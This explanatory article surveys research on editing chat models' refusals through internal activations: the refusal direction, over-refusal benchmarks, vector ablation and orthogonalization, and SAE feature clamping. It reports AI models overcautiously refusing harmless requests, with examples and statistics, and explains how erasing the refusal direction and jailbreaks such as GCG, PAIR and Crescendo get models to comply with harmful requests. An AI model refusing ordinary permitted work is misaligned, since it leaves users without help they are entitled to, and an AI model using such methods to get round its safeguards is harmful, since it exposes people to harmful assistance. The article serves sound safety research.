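# Editing a language model's refusals: reducing over-refusal and strengthening refusal through internal representations

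## What is the refusal direction, and what is over-refusal?

A refusal is a reply in which a chat model declines a request. Developers train models such as Llama, Gemma and Claude to refuse requests for harmful help, but the trained models sometimes answer requests they should have declined or decline harmless ones. A developer can respond by training the model further or by writing a system prompt, a set of instructions that the model reads before every conversation. A newer option, steering, changes a model's behaviour without retraining by altering its activations, the numbers it computes while producing each word. Researchers have tried steering on refusal in particular because refusal has, at least to a first approximation, a very simple internal form.

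### Activations as points, behaviours as directions

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it keeps a running vector of numbers, called the residual stream. The vector starts as an encoding of that token alone. Each layer then adds to it twice. An attention block adds information from earlier tokens, and then a second block processes the result and adds its own output. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into probabilities for the next token. In Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, the vector has 4,096 entries, so its value at a given layer and token position, called the activation, is a point in 4,096-dimensional space.

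Many researchers think that models represent concepts as directions in this space, and earlier studies had found candidate directions for truth, sentiment, humour and topic. In a simplified two-dimensional example, each prompt is a dot on a graph. The dots for harmful prompts cluster towards the upper right, and the dots for harmless prompts cluster towards the lower left. An arrow runs from the centre of the harmless cluster to the centre of the harmful one. A dot's position along that arrow roughly measures how much the prompt resembles a harmful one at that layer.

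That measurement is called projection. A perpendicular from the dot meets the line through the arrow at some point, and the projection is that point's position along the line. If the arrow has length 1 and points along (0.6, 0.8), a dot at (5, 0) has a projection of 5 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = 3. The dot's position then splits into a part along the arrow, (1.8, 2.4), and a remainder at right angles to it, (3.2, −2.4). An edit can change the part along the arrow and leave the remainder unchanged. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, the remainder covers all but one dimension, which is why people hope such edits can be precise.

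### One direction for refusal

To find the arrow in a real model, researchers mostly use difference-in-means, which is just the subtraction of one average from another:

$$
\mathbf{r}_i^{(l)} \;=\; \frac{1}{|D_{\text{harmful}}|}\sum_{t \in D_{\text{harmful}}} \mathbf{x}_i^{(l)}(t) \;-\; \frac{1}{|D_{\text{harmless}}|}\sum_{t \in D_{\text{harmless}}} \mathbf{x}_i^{(l)}(t)
$$

Here $\mathbf{x}_i^{(l)}(t)$ is the residual stream activation at layer $l$ and token position $i$ when the model processes prompt $t$. Features that the two sets of prompts share, such as being English instructions in a chat format, roughly cancel, but differences between the sets remain, including ones unrelated to refusal, such as typical topic. So the formula alone does not establish that a model *uses* the resulting vector when it refuses. Testing that requires changing the activations and observing the model's behaviour.

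Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, did this for 13 open chat models from five families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They averaged activations over 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts, using the tokens that follow the user's text in the chat format, after the model has processed the whole request but before it begins its reply. This gave one candidate vector for each layer and token position. For each model, they kept the vector that best controlled refusal on separate prompts while having little effect on other behaviour.

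Adding that vector to the residual stream at a single layer made the models refuse ordinary requests. When asked for three benefits of yoga, Gemma 7B replied that it could not provide them because yoga can be dangerous. Erasing the direction made the models refuse far fewer harmful requests. The refusal direction, along which refused and answered prompts differ, is therefore a cause of refusals.

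Describing refusal as a single direction now looks slightly too strong. Wollschläger and colleagues argued in 2025 that a cone spanned by several directions describes refusal better than one line. Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, confirmed in Llama 3.1 8B that one vector captures refusals of harmful requests well, but found that mistaken refusals of harmless requests follow directions that vary with the task, such as translation or sentiment analysis. They compared the average direction of the mistaken refusals with the ordinary refusal direction using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. At one middle layer it was 0.41, an angle of about 66 degrees. The directions overlap enough that changing one kind of refusal also changes the other, but it may still be possible to separate them.

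### Refusing the harmless

Over-refusal is declining a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. *OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) defines it slightly more broadly, as any refusal when a safe and plausible answer was possible. Other papers call much the same thing "false refusal", "exaggerated safety" or "overkill". A pseudo-harmful prompt is a harmless request whose wording makes this mistake likely. The stock example is "how do I kill a Python process?", a question about stopping a program. *Surgical, Cheap, and Flexible* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) includes a reply in which Llama 2 7B refused someone who wanted to kill the lights in a room, on the grounds that it should not encourage violent activities. Declining a request that really is harmful is called a true refusal.

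Over-refusal was severe in some early chat models. In *XSTest*, Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) asked the largest Llama 2 chat model 250 plainly safe questions, using Meta's original system prompt. The model fully refused 38% of them, and refused but then answered another 21.6%. When asked where to buy a can of coke, it warned about illegal drugs. It did worst on questions with an explicitly safe setting, fully refusing 24 of 25. For example, when asked how to kill someone in the video game Call of Duty, it said it could not advise on killing "whether in a video game or in real life". Meta withdrew the system prompt after this and other criticism, and without it full refusals fell to 14%.

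Röttger and colleagues attributed over-refusal to oversensitivity to particular words. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the OverKill in Large Language Models*, looked for this oversensitivity inside two 7-billion-parameter models. They had the models classify sentences as safe or unsafe and estimated how much a word like "kill" contributed to the classification. The word contributed about as much when the target was a Python process as when it was a person, and its contribution grew when a system prompt stressed safety. An, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic Pseudo-Harmful Prompt Generation for Evaluating False Refusals in Large Language Models*, found many harmless prompts that trigger refusals without containing any alarming word, so particular words are not the whole explanation.

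Over-refusal leaves a user's ordinary question unanswered, often with an insulting suggestion about the motive. These questions can be important. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) announced a fix for needless interventions by the filters around one of the company's models, and listed interpreting lab results and understanding symptoms among the things users should find easier. An and colleagues add that over-refusal can undermine safety indirectly, because developers loosen their moderation under pressure from annoyed users, who may also become hostile to the values behind it. This argument is plausible, but they did not measure the effect.

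### How researchers count refusals

Researchers in this area repeatedly use four sets of test prompts, which differ enough that a refusal rate is hard to interpret without knowing which set was used.

XSTest is a small, handmade test set. It has 250 safe prompts, 25 of each of ten types, including words with two meanings, figures of speech, definitions, historical events and questions about fictional characters. Röttger and colleagues also made 200 unsafe prompts by changing the safe ones as little as possible, so that "kill a Python process" becomes "kill a person". Without the unsafe prompts, a model that answered everything would get a perfect score.

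For OKTest, Shi and colleagues collected over a thousand sensitive words, had GPT-4 write safe questions around them, and checked the results by hand. The test has 300 questions.

OR-Bench uses models to generate its prompts instead of writing them by hand, which allows a much larger set. Cui and colleagues used an open model with few safety restrictions to write harmful requests and to rewrite each into five borderline but harmless ones. Three other models then voted on which rewrites were safe. The benchmark has 80,000 prompts in ten categories, including a hard subset of about 1,000 that several of the strongest models of the time refused. It also has 600 toxic prompts to detect models that answer indiscriminately. The team estimates that fewer than 2% of the prompts that passed the vote are actually harmful.

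An and colleagues generated the 3,260 prompts in PHTest with a search procedure that looks for fluent text likely to make a particular open model refuse, then labelled them by hand as harmless (2,069) or controversial (1,191). The labels are the dataset's most useful feature because they separate refusals of harmless prompts, which are bugs, from refusals of controversial ones, which may be the developer's policy. Between Claude 2.1 and Claude 3 Sonnet, refusals fell from 70% to 34% on the harmless prompts but only from 87% to 62% on the controversial ones. XSTest showed no improvement between the same two models.

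Over-refusal tests vary widely in difficulty. *Please refuse to answer me!* (2026) reports that Llama 3 8B refused 5.2% of XSTest's safe prompts, 25.3% of OKTest and 67.2% of OR-Bench. Results can also differ on the same test. Wang and colleagues found that the same model answered 96% of their OKTest questions, so it refused at most 4%. Because a different sample of questions or a different scoring rule could explain that difference, comparisons within one paper are much safer than comparisons across papers.

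Most papers on steering report a compliance rate, the share of prompts that a model answers instead of refusing. It should be high on harmless prompts and low on harmful ones. Deciding what counts as an answer is difficult. The simplest method is to search each reply for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot" and count a match as a refusal. The alternative is to have a second language model, the judge, read and classify each reply.

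Phrase matching is often good enough. Cui and colleagues compared it with a GPT-4 judge on samples of their prompts and found differences of 2.4% for one model and 1.2% for another. But it misses refusals that use none of the listed phrases. Röttger and colleagues, whose annotators read every reply, counted a model's suggestion to decorate a piñata instead of smashing it as a full refusal. A search for apologies would have counted it as compliance. Phrase matching also doesn't measure whether a reply makes sense, or whether a reply to a harmful request contains anything harmful. These weaknesses matter more for steered models than for ordinary ones, since an edit might remove the apology without making the reply more helpful. Arditi and colleagues used phrase matching and added a judge model for replies to harmful prompts, as did Wang and colleagues.

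### Why one dial is not enough

By 2026 over-refusal had become rare in at least some frontier models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports that the model refused 0% of benign prompts about sensitive subjects when run without a system prompt, and 0.34% on claude.ai, where it runs with one. The test used Anthropic's own prompts, which covered 16 policy areas and seven languages and were probably much easier than OR-Bench's hard subset. It also left out the separate safeguards that surround the model in use. *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published when Anthropic launched the earlier Fable 5, reports that those safeguards stepped in during fewer than 5% of sessions on average and sometimes caught harmless requests. Editing the model's activations would not fix these safeguards' mistakes.

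According to the system card, the system prompt that raised Fable 5.1's over-refusal from zero to 0.34% also raised its share of harmless replies to harmful requests from 94.67% to 99.53%. That is a good trade-off, but it is far worse in older and smaller models. When Wang and colleagues gave Llama 3 8B the default safety prompt from Llama 2, its compliance with one set of harmful requests fell from 3.1% to 1.5%, while its compliance with harmless prompts from OR-Bench's hard subset fell from 27.3% to 0.7%. Across the 32 models that Cui and colleagues tested, the ranking by refusal of toxic prompts and the ranking by over-refusal had a correlation of 0.89. Most of these models became safer by refusing more prompts of every kind, including harmless ones.

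Moving a model along the refusal direction has the same defect, because it makes all refusals more likely or all of them less likely. Constructive work on steering tries to improve on this. Some of it aims to reduce refusals of harmless prompts, which Wang and colleagues do by removing a separate vector for over-refusal. Other work aims to strengthen refusals of harmful prompts, including jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's refusals), mainly by adding a vector to the residual stream or turning up a single learned feature of the model's activations.

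## How can removing one vector reduce over-refusal but keep true refusals?

Ablating the refusal direction, which means removing each activation's component along it, is a poor way to reduce over-refusal. When Maskey and colleagues did this in Llama 3.1 8B, refusals of harmful requests fell from 68% to 20%, and mistaken refusals fell by less. Wang and colleagues instead look for a second vector that accounts for the mistaken refusals, subtract the part it shares with the refusal direction, and ablate the rest.

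Removing one vector can reduce over-refusal and keep true refusals only if a model's activations differ between harmful and pseudo-harmful prompts even when it refuses both. There is some evidence that they do. In *On Prompt-Driven Safeguarding for Large Language Models*, Zheng, Yin and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 write 100 pairs of questions, one harmful and one harmless. Both questions in a pair used the same verb, such as capturing a person and capturing precious moments with a camera. They gave the questions to eight chat models with 7 billion parameters. In the last layer's activations, a straight line separated most of the harmful questions from the harmless ones. Adding a safety prompt moved both groups towards refusal without widening the gap between them, and Llama 2 7B went from refusing 4% of the harmless questions to refusing 21%.

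Those harmless questions were fairly easy. In *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026) used harmless prompts that models are likely to refuse by mistake. In Llama 2 7B, the activations for these prompts were visibly separate from those for harmful prompts at layer 13, but the two groups overlapped more and more in deeper layers. Chen and colleagues judged this from two-dimensional plots, which can hide a separation in other dimensions. The pattern still suggests that the choice of layer matters when extracting a vector for over-refusal.

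### Two vectors from three sets of prompts

Wang and colleagues start with 128 harmful prompts, 128 harmless ones and 128 pseudo-harmful ones. They apply difference-in-means twice, with the harmless prompts as the baseline both times:

$$
\mathbf{r} = \bar{\mathbf{x}}_{\text{harmful}} - \bar{\mathbf{x}}_{\text{harmless}}, \qquad
\mathbf{w} = \bar{\mathbf{x}}_{\text{pseudo-harmful}} - \bar{\mathbf{x}}_{\text{harmless}}
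$$

Each $\bar{\mathbf{x}}$ is an average activation at one layer and token position. The vector $\mathbf{r}$ is the ordinary refusal direction, here the true-refusal vector, and $\mathbf{w}$ is the false-refusal vector.

As in the work of Arditi and colleagues, this produces a candidate for every combination of layer and position, and most candidates are useless. To choose among them, Wang and colleagues use 32 validation prompts and a refusal score. The score depends on the first token of the reply. Refusals tend to open with one of a few tokens, such as the "I" of "I cannot", so the probability of those tokens is a rough measure of how likely the model is to refuse. If $P$ is their total probability, the score is the log-odds:

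$$
\text{refusal score} = \log \frac{P}{1-P}
$$

A model that puts 90% of its probability on refusal tokens scores about 2.2, one at 50% scores 0, and one at 10% scores about −2.2. Removing a good candidate for $\mathbf{w}$ lowers the score on pseudo-harmful prompts. Searching through the candidates takes little compute because each prompt requires only one output token.

A low refusal score alone would be a bad criterion, since damaging the model would also make it less likely to begin with "I cannot". Wang and colleagues therefore discard any candidate whose removal changes the model's output probabilities too much. They measure the change with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they become more different, and they set the limit at 0.2. For example, if a model gave two possible next tokens equal probability and the edit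 changed the split to 80–20, the divergence would be about 0.22, just over the limit.

### Subtracting the overlap

Ablating $\mathbf{w}$ as it stands greatly weakens true refusals. In Llama 2 7B, it raised compliance with harmful prompts from 2.3% to 46.1%. Pseudo-harmful prompts resemble harmful ones and the model refuses many of them, so $\mathbf{w}$, the difference between pseudo-harmful and harmless prompts, has a large component along $\mathbf{r}$. Removing $\mathbf{w}$ therefore removes part of the mechanism for true refusals.

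The remedy is orthogonalization, which subtracts from $\mathbf{w}$ its own component along $\mathbf{r}$. With $\mathbf{r}$ scaled to length 1, the formula is

$$
\mathbf{w}' = \mathbf{w} - \lambda\, \mathbf{r}\,(\mathbf{r}\cdot\mathbf{w})
$$

The number $\lambda$ sets how much of the overlap to subtract: none at 0, all of it at 1. Wang and colleagues then ablate $\mathbf{w}'$ from the residual stream. Writing $\hat{\mathbf{w}}'$ for $\mathbf{w}'$ scaled to length 1, each activation $\mathbf{x}$ becomes

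$$
\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{w}}'\,(\hat{\mathbf{w}}'\cdot\mathbf{x})
$$

With the overlap removed from the ablated vector, Llama 2 7B complied with 3.1% of harmful prompts, compared with 2.3% when unedited and 46.1% when the raw vector was ablated.

As a two-dimensional example, let $\mathbf{r}$ = (1, 0), $\mathbf{w}$ = (0.6, 0.8) and the activation $\mathbf{x}$ = (3, 2). The activation's component along the true-refusal vector $\mathbf{r}$ is 3.

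- At $\lambda = 0$, $\mathbf{w}'$ is just $\mathbf{w}$. The projection of $\mathbf{x}$ onto it is 3 × 0.6 + 2 × 0.8 = 3.4. Ablation subtracts 3.4 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.04, 2.72) and leaves (0.96, −0.72). The component along $\mathbf{r}$ has dropped from 3 to 0.96.
- At $\lambda = 0.8$, $\mathbf{w}'$ is (0.12, 0.8), which points almost straight up. Ablating it leaves about (2.64, −0.40), so most of the component along $\mathbf{r}$ survives.
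- At $\lambda = 1$, $\mathbf{w}'$ is (0, 0.8), at right angles to $\mathbf{r}$. Ablation leaves (3, 0), and the component along $\mathbf{r}$ is still exactly 3.

The general rule follows from taking the dot product of the ablation formula with $\mathbf{r}$:

$$
\mathbf{r}\cdot\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{r}\cdot\mathbf{x} - (\mathbf{r}\cdot\hat{\mathbf{w}}')(\hat{\mathbf{w}}'\cdot\mathbf{x})
$$

Ablating a vector changes an activation's component along $\mathbf{r}$ in proportion to the overlap between $\mathbf{r}$ and the ablated vector. At $\lambda = 1$ the overlap is zero, so this component stays the same for every activation.

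This guarantee covers only one vector $\mathbf{r}$ at the moment of the edit. Later layers take the altered activation as input and may add less along $\mathbf{r}$ than they otherwise would. And if true refusals depend on several directions, as Wollschläger and colleagues argue, protecting one does not protect the others. The case for the method therefore rests on the measured 3.1%, and the algebra only explains why one might expect a number that low.

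Setting $\lambda$ below 1 is also useful, because it gives up some of the true-refusal component to make the model more permissive about borderline requests. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with a question about cooking fish, to which the same model replies differently depending on $\lambda$. A developer could in principle choose a value to suit a product, but one prompt is little evidence of how smoothly the behaviour changes between the extremes.

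### What the edit gained and cost in five models

Wang and colleagues tested the edit on five open chat models from 2023 and 2024, the largest with 70 billion parameters. The biggest reported gains were on OR-Bench's hard subset, where compliance rose from 14.8% to 65.6% in Llama 2 7B and from 27.3% to 47.6% in Llama 3 8B. These are large improvements for an edit that involves no training, but Llama 2 7B still refused about a third of these harmless prompts and Llama 3 8B refused more than half.

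Results on OKTest improved much less, and in several models they barely changed. Llama 3 8B had little room to improve because it already answered 96% of the questions, but Llama 2 70B had more room and still went from 67.0% to 66.0%. The vector that accounts for refusals on one set of pseudo-harmful prompts apparently does not account for refusals on all such prompts. Maskey and colleagues' finding that the direction varies with the task is consistent with this.

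Harmful compliance rose slightly. In Llama 2 7B it went from 1.6% to 5.4% of 128 prompts, or from two prompts to seven. (These figures differ from the 2.3% and 3.1% above partly because Wang and colleagues used phrase matching in the earlier comparison and WildGuard, a model trained to classify harmful content, in this one.) The increase is small next to the gain on OR-Bench, but it more than triples the original rate, and with so few prompts the true increase could be much smaller or larger.

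The edit did little harm to general ability. The largest reported drop on standard knowledge and reasoning tests was 1.1 points, for Llama 3 8B on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions.

### Writing the edit into the weights

The edit described so far happens while the model runs, with software intercepting each activation and subtracting a component. Wang and colleagues also describe an equivalent change to the weights, the fixed numbers that training produces, and this is the main reason they can say the method takes little compute.

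The equivalence holds because the residual stream is a running sum. If none of the contributions to it has a component along $\hat{\mathbf{w}}'$, the sum has none either. Each contribution comes out of a matrix $W$ that the model multiplies by some internal vector $\mathbf{t}$. So it is enough to replace every such matrix with

$$
W_{\text{new}} = W - \hat{\mathbf{w}}'\,\hat{\mathbf{w}}'^{\top} W
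$$

The new output, $W_{\text{new}}\mathbf{t}$, equals the old output $W\mathbf{t}$ minus its component along $\hat{\mathbf{w}}'$. This is the same subtraction as before, now built into the weights. The edit has to cover everything that writes to the residual stream: the token embeddings, the output matrices of the attention and MLP blocks, and any bias terms those blocks add.

A developer makes this edit once. The edited model has the same size and structure as the original, so it runs at the same speed and works with the same software. The edit applies to every prompt from every user. It is hard to undo because the edited matrices no longer contain the deleted component, so trying a different $\lambda$ requires a copy of the original weights.

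### Other ways to reduce over-refusal

Wang and colleagues compared their XSTest results with those of four earlier methods. They took the figures for those methods from *Nothing in Excess* (Cao, Yang and Zhao, 2024), which tested all four on Llama 2 7B.

One of the four is Cao and colleagues' own method, SCANS, a form of conditional steering. It estimates whether a prompt is harmful by appending a word such as "Sure", recording how the activation shifts, and comparing that shift with the average shift for known harmful prompts. If the two are similar enough, SCANS adds the ordinary refusal vector in the middle layers. Otherwise it subtracts the vector.

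Self-CD, by Shi and colleagues, changes the output probabilities rather than the activations. At each token, it runs the model with and without a safety prompt. The difference between the two outputs indicates which words the safety prompt promotes, typically words like "sorry". Self-CD then subtracts 2.5 times that difference from the output produced with the safety prompt, which makes the model less likely to refuse than it normally is.

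The other two methods, SafeDecoding and DRO, are odd choices for this comparison because they are mainly meant to make models safer. SafeDecoding combines the model's token probabilities with those of a second copy trained to be more cautious. DRO replaces the words of a safety prompt with trained vectors that move harmful prompts towards refusal and harmless ones away from it. Zheng and colleagues reported that DRO cut compliance with one set of harmful requests from 10.3% to 1.4%.

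Cao and colleagues published refusal rates. The table converts their results on harmless prompts into compliance rates.

| Method | XSTest, safe prompts answered | OKTest answered | OR-Bench hard subset answered | XSTest, unsafe prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified Llama 2 7B | 42.0% | 46.3% | 8.9% | 100% |
| SafeDecoding | 24.4% | 40.7% | 0% | 99.5% |
| DRO | 58.5% | 67.7% | 19.9% | 98.4% |
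| Self-CD | 85.2% | 82.7% | 27.8% | 97.5% |
| SCANS | 90.8% | 99.7% | 39.8% | 93.5% |

Wang and colleagues' version of the XSTest column wrongly lists SafeDecoding at 75.2% compliance. Cao and colleagues found that it *refused* 75.6% of the safe prompts, so it made over-refusal worse, as one would expect from its purpose. The column also lists SCANS at 91.8%, a smaller error, since the original figure works out at 90.8%. The reruns also differ somewhat from the first reports. Shi and colleagues measured a refusal rate of 10.0% for Self-CD, compared with 14.8% in Cao and colleagues' reproduction on the same model and test.

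XSTest is also a poor basis for ranking Wang and colleagues' own method, because their main results give 42.4% for Llama 2 7B where another of their tables gives 57.6%. The two figures add up to exactly 100, so one of them is probably a refusal rate printed as a compliance rate. OR-Bench's hard subset allows a cleaner comparison with SCANS. Ablating $\mathbf{w}'$ raised compliance by 51 percentage points, from 14.8% to 65.6%, and SCANS raised it by 31, from 8.9% to 39.8%. The starting rates differ, so the two teams' set-ups were not identical, but the gap is wide enough that ablation probably does better on these prompts. SCANS looks stronger on OKTest, where it nearly eliminated refusals.

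The methods' drawbacks differ more clearly. SCANS reduced Llama 2 7B's score on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, from 47.2 to 40.5, although a 13-billion-parameter model lost only 0.6 points. SCANS slowed generation by about 2%, while Self-CD has to compute every token twice. SCANS also depends heavily on the threshold at which it classifies a prompt as harmful. With the chosen value of 0.75, it refused 9.2% of XSTest's safe prompts and 93.5% of the unsafe ones. At 0.70 the rates were 33.2% and 99.5%, and at 0.80 they were 3.6% and 71.0%. Wang and colleagues' edit has no such classifier to tune, so it can treat two prompts differently only through differences already present in their activations.

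Later work separates the two kinds of refusal during training. Dabas, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Just Enough Shifts*, identify the parts of the activations that trigger refusals and reduce over-refusal by retraining a single layer. Chen and colleagues apply orthogonalization to gradients, the adjustments to a model's weights computed from each training example. They found that harmful examples, which teach the model to refuse, produce very similar gradients, and that these gradients also tend to teach it to refuse pseudo-harmful prompts. Their method finds the few directions that dominate the harmful examples' gradients and removes them from the pseudo-harmful examples' gradients, leaving the harmful ones unchanged. It uses the same subtraction that turns $\mathbf{w}$ into $\mathbf{w}'$, but with several directions instead of one. On over-refusal, it beat the next-best method by up to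 14% in relative terms, with no loss of safety, but it requires a training run and a labelled dataset.

The same subtraction may be useful beyond refusal. Steering vectors built for unrelated purposes can make a model more willing to help with harmful requests. *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible*, a 2026 machine learning conference paper, traces this harm to a component that contributes little to the vector's intended effect. Removing one direction from the steering vector restored the models' safety while leaving the vector nearly as useful. An optimization procedure searches for the direction that harms safety most, while keeping the intended effect and limiting false refusals. Wang and colleagues used a simpler method, taking the difference between two averages.

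## Does strengthening refusal inside a model make it safer, and at what cost?

The simplest way to strengthen refusal is vector addition, which pushes activations along the refusal direction. At one chosen layer $l$, and at every token position, it replaces the activation $\mathbf{x}_l$ with

$$
\mathbf{x}'_l = \mathbf{x}_l + \alpha\,\hat{\mathbf{r}}_l
$$

Here $\hat{\mathbf{r}}_l$ is the refusal direction scaled to length 1, and $\alpha$ sets the strength. Arditi and colleagues found that adding the direction at one layer is enough, whereas ablation has to cover every layer.

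Wang and colleagues added this vector to Llama 2 7B while also ablating their vector for over-refusal, to test whether the two edits together would make the model both safer and more helpful. With $\alpha$ at 0.2 or above, the model complied with few harmful requests, but it also answered few of OR-Bench's hard prompts, scored lower on MMLU and ARC-Challenge, and got worse at predicting ordinary text, a rough sign of lost fluency. Its score on TruthfulQA rose, from 45.3 to 64.6 at one combination of settings. TruthfulQA asks questions that people often answer with a popular misconception, and it rewards cautious replies and refusals. Wang and colleagues read the model's replies and found that it was more cautious and refused more often, so the higher score doesn't mean that it knew more.

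Addition does more damage than ablation because it shifts every activation by the same amount, whether or not the prompt is harmful, while ablation barely changes an activation that has only a small component along the vector. In *AlphaSteer*, Sheng, Shen and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of adding a strong refusal vector on every prompt. Llama 3.1 8B resisted all of the jailbreaks they tried, up from 48%, but it answered only 4% of XSTest's safe prompts, down from 92.4%. Qwen 2.5 7B still answered 71.6% of the safe prompts, but its score on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, fell from 96% to 1%.

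### Turning up one learned feature

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) might isolate refusal better than a difference-in-means vector, which may capture much more than refusal. An SAE is a network trained to represent an activation with a few active entries, called features, from a large set, and then reconstruct the activation from them. Ideally, each feature represents one concept. In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) looked for a refusal feature in Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model that had already had extensive safety training.

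Their edit has four steps:

1. Encode the activation $\mathbf{x}$ as a vector of features, $\mathbf{z} = E(\mathbf{x})$. Their SAE has 24,576 features, of which at most 32 are active at a time.
2. Clamp one feature, which means replacing its value $z_i$ with a fixed number $c$. Call the result $\mathbf{z}'$.
3. Decode $\mathbf{z}'$ back into an activation, $D(\mathbf{z}')$.
4. Add back the reconstruction error, $\mathbf{x} - D(\mathbf{z})$, which is the part of the original activation that the SAE fails to reproduce.

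The decoder in this kind of SAE is linear, so most of this cancels:

$$
\mathbf{x}' = D(\mathbf{z}') + \mathbf{x} - D(\mathbf{z}) = \mathbf{x} + (c - z_i)\,\mathbf{d}_i
$$

The vector $\mathbf{d}_i$ is the feature's direction in the residual stream, so clamping is vector addition with a learned vector, scaled to bring the feature up to $c$. Where the feature was inactive, the edit adds the full $c\,\mathbf{d}_i$. Clamping a refusal feature to a high value therefore changes activations most on text unrelated to refusal.

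Training the SAE on two billion tokens of mostly general web text took about a week on a single Nvidia A100 graphics processor. O'Brien and colleagues trained one at every sixth layer and chose layer 6 because its SAE rebuilt activations far more accurately than the others. Accuracy is a sensible criterion for choosing an SAE, but it doesn't show where refusal happens. In Llama 3 8B, which has the same number of layers as Phi-3 Mini, Wang and colleagues found the most effective refusal vectors around layer 13.

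O'Brien and colleagues began their search for a refusal feature with one prompt, a request for a manual on making a Molotov cocktail. Phi-3 Mini refused, and 52 features were active on at least two tokens of its refusal. They clamped each feature to 12 in turn and tested the model on 250 prompts from WildGuard, a collection of safe and unsafe prompts that includes many role-plays and hypothetical scenarios. Feature 22373 raised refusals of unsafe prompts the most, to 97%, and they used it in their main experiments, but it also raised refusals of safe prompts to 65%. The second-best feature at raising refusals of unsafe prompts, 20528, looks like a better trade-off, with the model refusing 84% of unsafe prompts and 18% of safe ones.

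### What clamping gained and cost

The table gives O'Brien and colleagues' results for feature 22373 at two clamp values, along with two other ways to strengthen refusal. One is a system prompt with instructions to be responsible and to refuse users who keep insisting. The other, attention steering, increases the weight that 64 of the model's attention heads give to that system prompt.

| Phi-3 Mini | Unsafe WildGuard prompts refused | Safe WildGuard prompts refused | Safe XSTest prompts refused | Multi-turn attacks that succeeded | MMLU | GSM8K |
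|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 58.3% | 6.0% | 21.6% | 55.9% | 68.8% | 82.5% |
| System prompt | 69.5% | 18.1% | 55.2% | 29.4% | 68.0% | 83.5% |
| Attention steering | 91.6% | 56.4% | 71.5% | 67.7% | 56.3% | 69.1% |
| Feature clamped to 10 | 90.7% | 40.6% | 36.4% | 42.7% | 58.6% | 70.0% |
| Feature clamped to 12 | 96.0% | 68.4% | 45.6% | 32.6% | 36.0% | 35.6% |

A useful edit should widen the gap between the refusal rates for unsafe and safe prompts. This one made the model refuse far more unsafe prompts, but the gap on WildGuard shrank from 52 points in the unmodified model to 50 at a clamp of 10 and 28 at a clamp of 12. Clamping a different feature, 20528, to 12 widened the gap to 60 points, so part of the poor trade-off comes from the choice of feature, though MMLU still fell to 57.5%.

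The multi-turn attacks used Crescendo, in which another model opens with innocent questions, such as the history of the Molotov cocktail, and works towards the harmful request over at most ten turns. O'Brien and colleagues ran about 100 conversations on each of five topics. Clamping to 12 cut the average success rate from 55.9% to 32.6%, and the system prompt apparently did slightly better with almost no loss of capability. That comparison is shaky because an appendix reports a success rate of 71.2% for what appears to be the same system prompt. O'Brien and colleagues attribute the discrepancy to the difficulty of using a language model as the judge. Attention steering's 67.7% should be compared with that higher figure, so it probably helped a little.

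The drop in MMLU is harder to explain than the over-refusal. The steered model answered benchmark questions wrongly, and O'Brien and colleagues found no case where it refused one. On MMLU's four-option questions, it picked C far more often than any other letter. Its accuracy on high school world history fell from 81% to 27%, about the level of guessing. On a GSM8K problem about a building with 120 flats, three quarters of them occupied, it answered that 270 were empty. Running the model through the SAE without clamping anything left MMLU at 66.5% and raised GSM8K slightly, so the SAE's imperfect reconstruction does not explain the errors.

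### Low clamps against automated attacks

O'Brien and colleagues also clamped features 22373 and 20528 together at much lower values, which worked well against a jailbreak called Greedy Coordinate Gradient. This attack automatically searches for a string of tokens that, when appended to a harmful request, makes the model likely to begin its reply with "Sure". Clamping at 4 cut the success rate of suffixes built against Phi-3 Mini itself from 53.8% to 13.0%, while MMLU fell only three points, to 65.8%, and GSM8K rose slightly. At 6, the attacks succeeded 3.3% of the time and MMLU was 61.7%.

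O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the suffixes work by suppressing refusal features, which clamping keeps active. That would explain why a low clamp is enough to stop them, and why low clamps did little against PAIR, an attack in which a language model keeps rewording the request in ordinary English. PAIR succeeded 91.4% of the time against the unmodified model, 86.9% with feature 22373 clamped at 4, and 10.0% with it clamped at 12. The attacker built the GCG suffixes against the unsteered model and might find new ones that work against the steered version. The reported GCG results also don't include how many harmless prompts the model refused at these settings.

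### Is refusal the problem, or steering?

The lost capability seems to come from strongly amplifying a feature, whatever it represents, rather than from refusal being entangled with everything else the model does. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by amplifying Feature 216, which is unrelated to safety and makes Phi-3 Mini talk about Western philosophy. The model then answered a question about cancelling a mobile subscription with remarks on Kant, and credited Alan Turing with creating the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles. In some tests, benchmark scores fell at least as far as they had with the refusal feature.

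The other check repeated the refusal experiment on Llama 3.1 8B. With its better refusal feature clamped to 2.5, refusals of unsafe WildGuard prompts rose from 59.8% to 80.0% and refusals of safe ones from 3.1% to 11.9%. MMLU fell from 68.0% to 59.1%, and GSM8K from 78.9% to 60.7%. Refusals of XSTest's safe prompts stayed at 8.0%. (The paper's main text prints 60.65% for this last figure, which is evidently the GSM8K score copied into the wrong column, since the appendix has 8.00%.)

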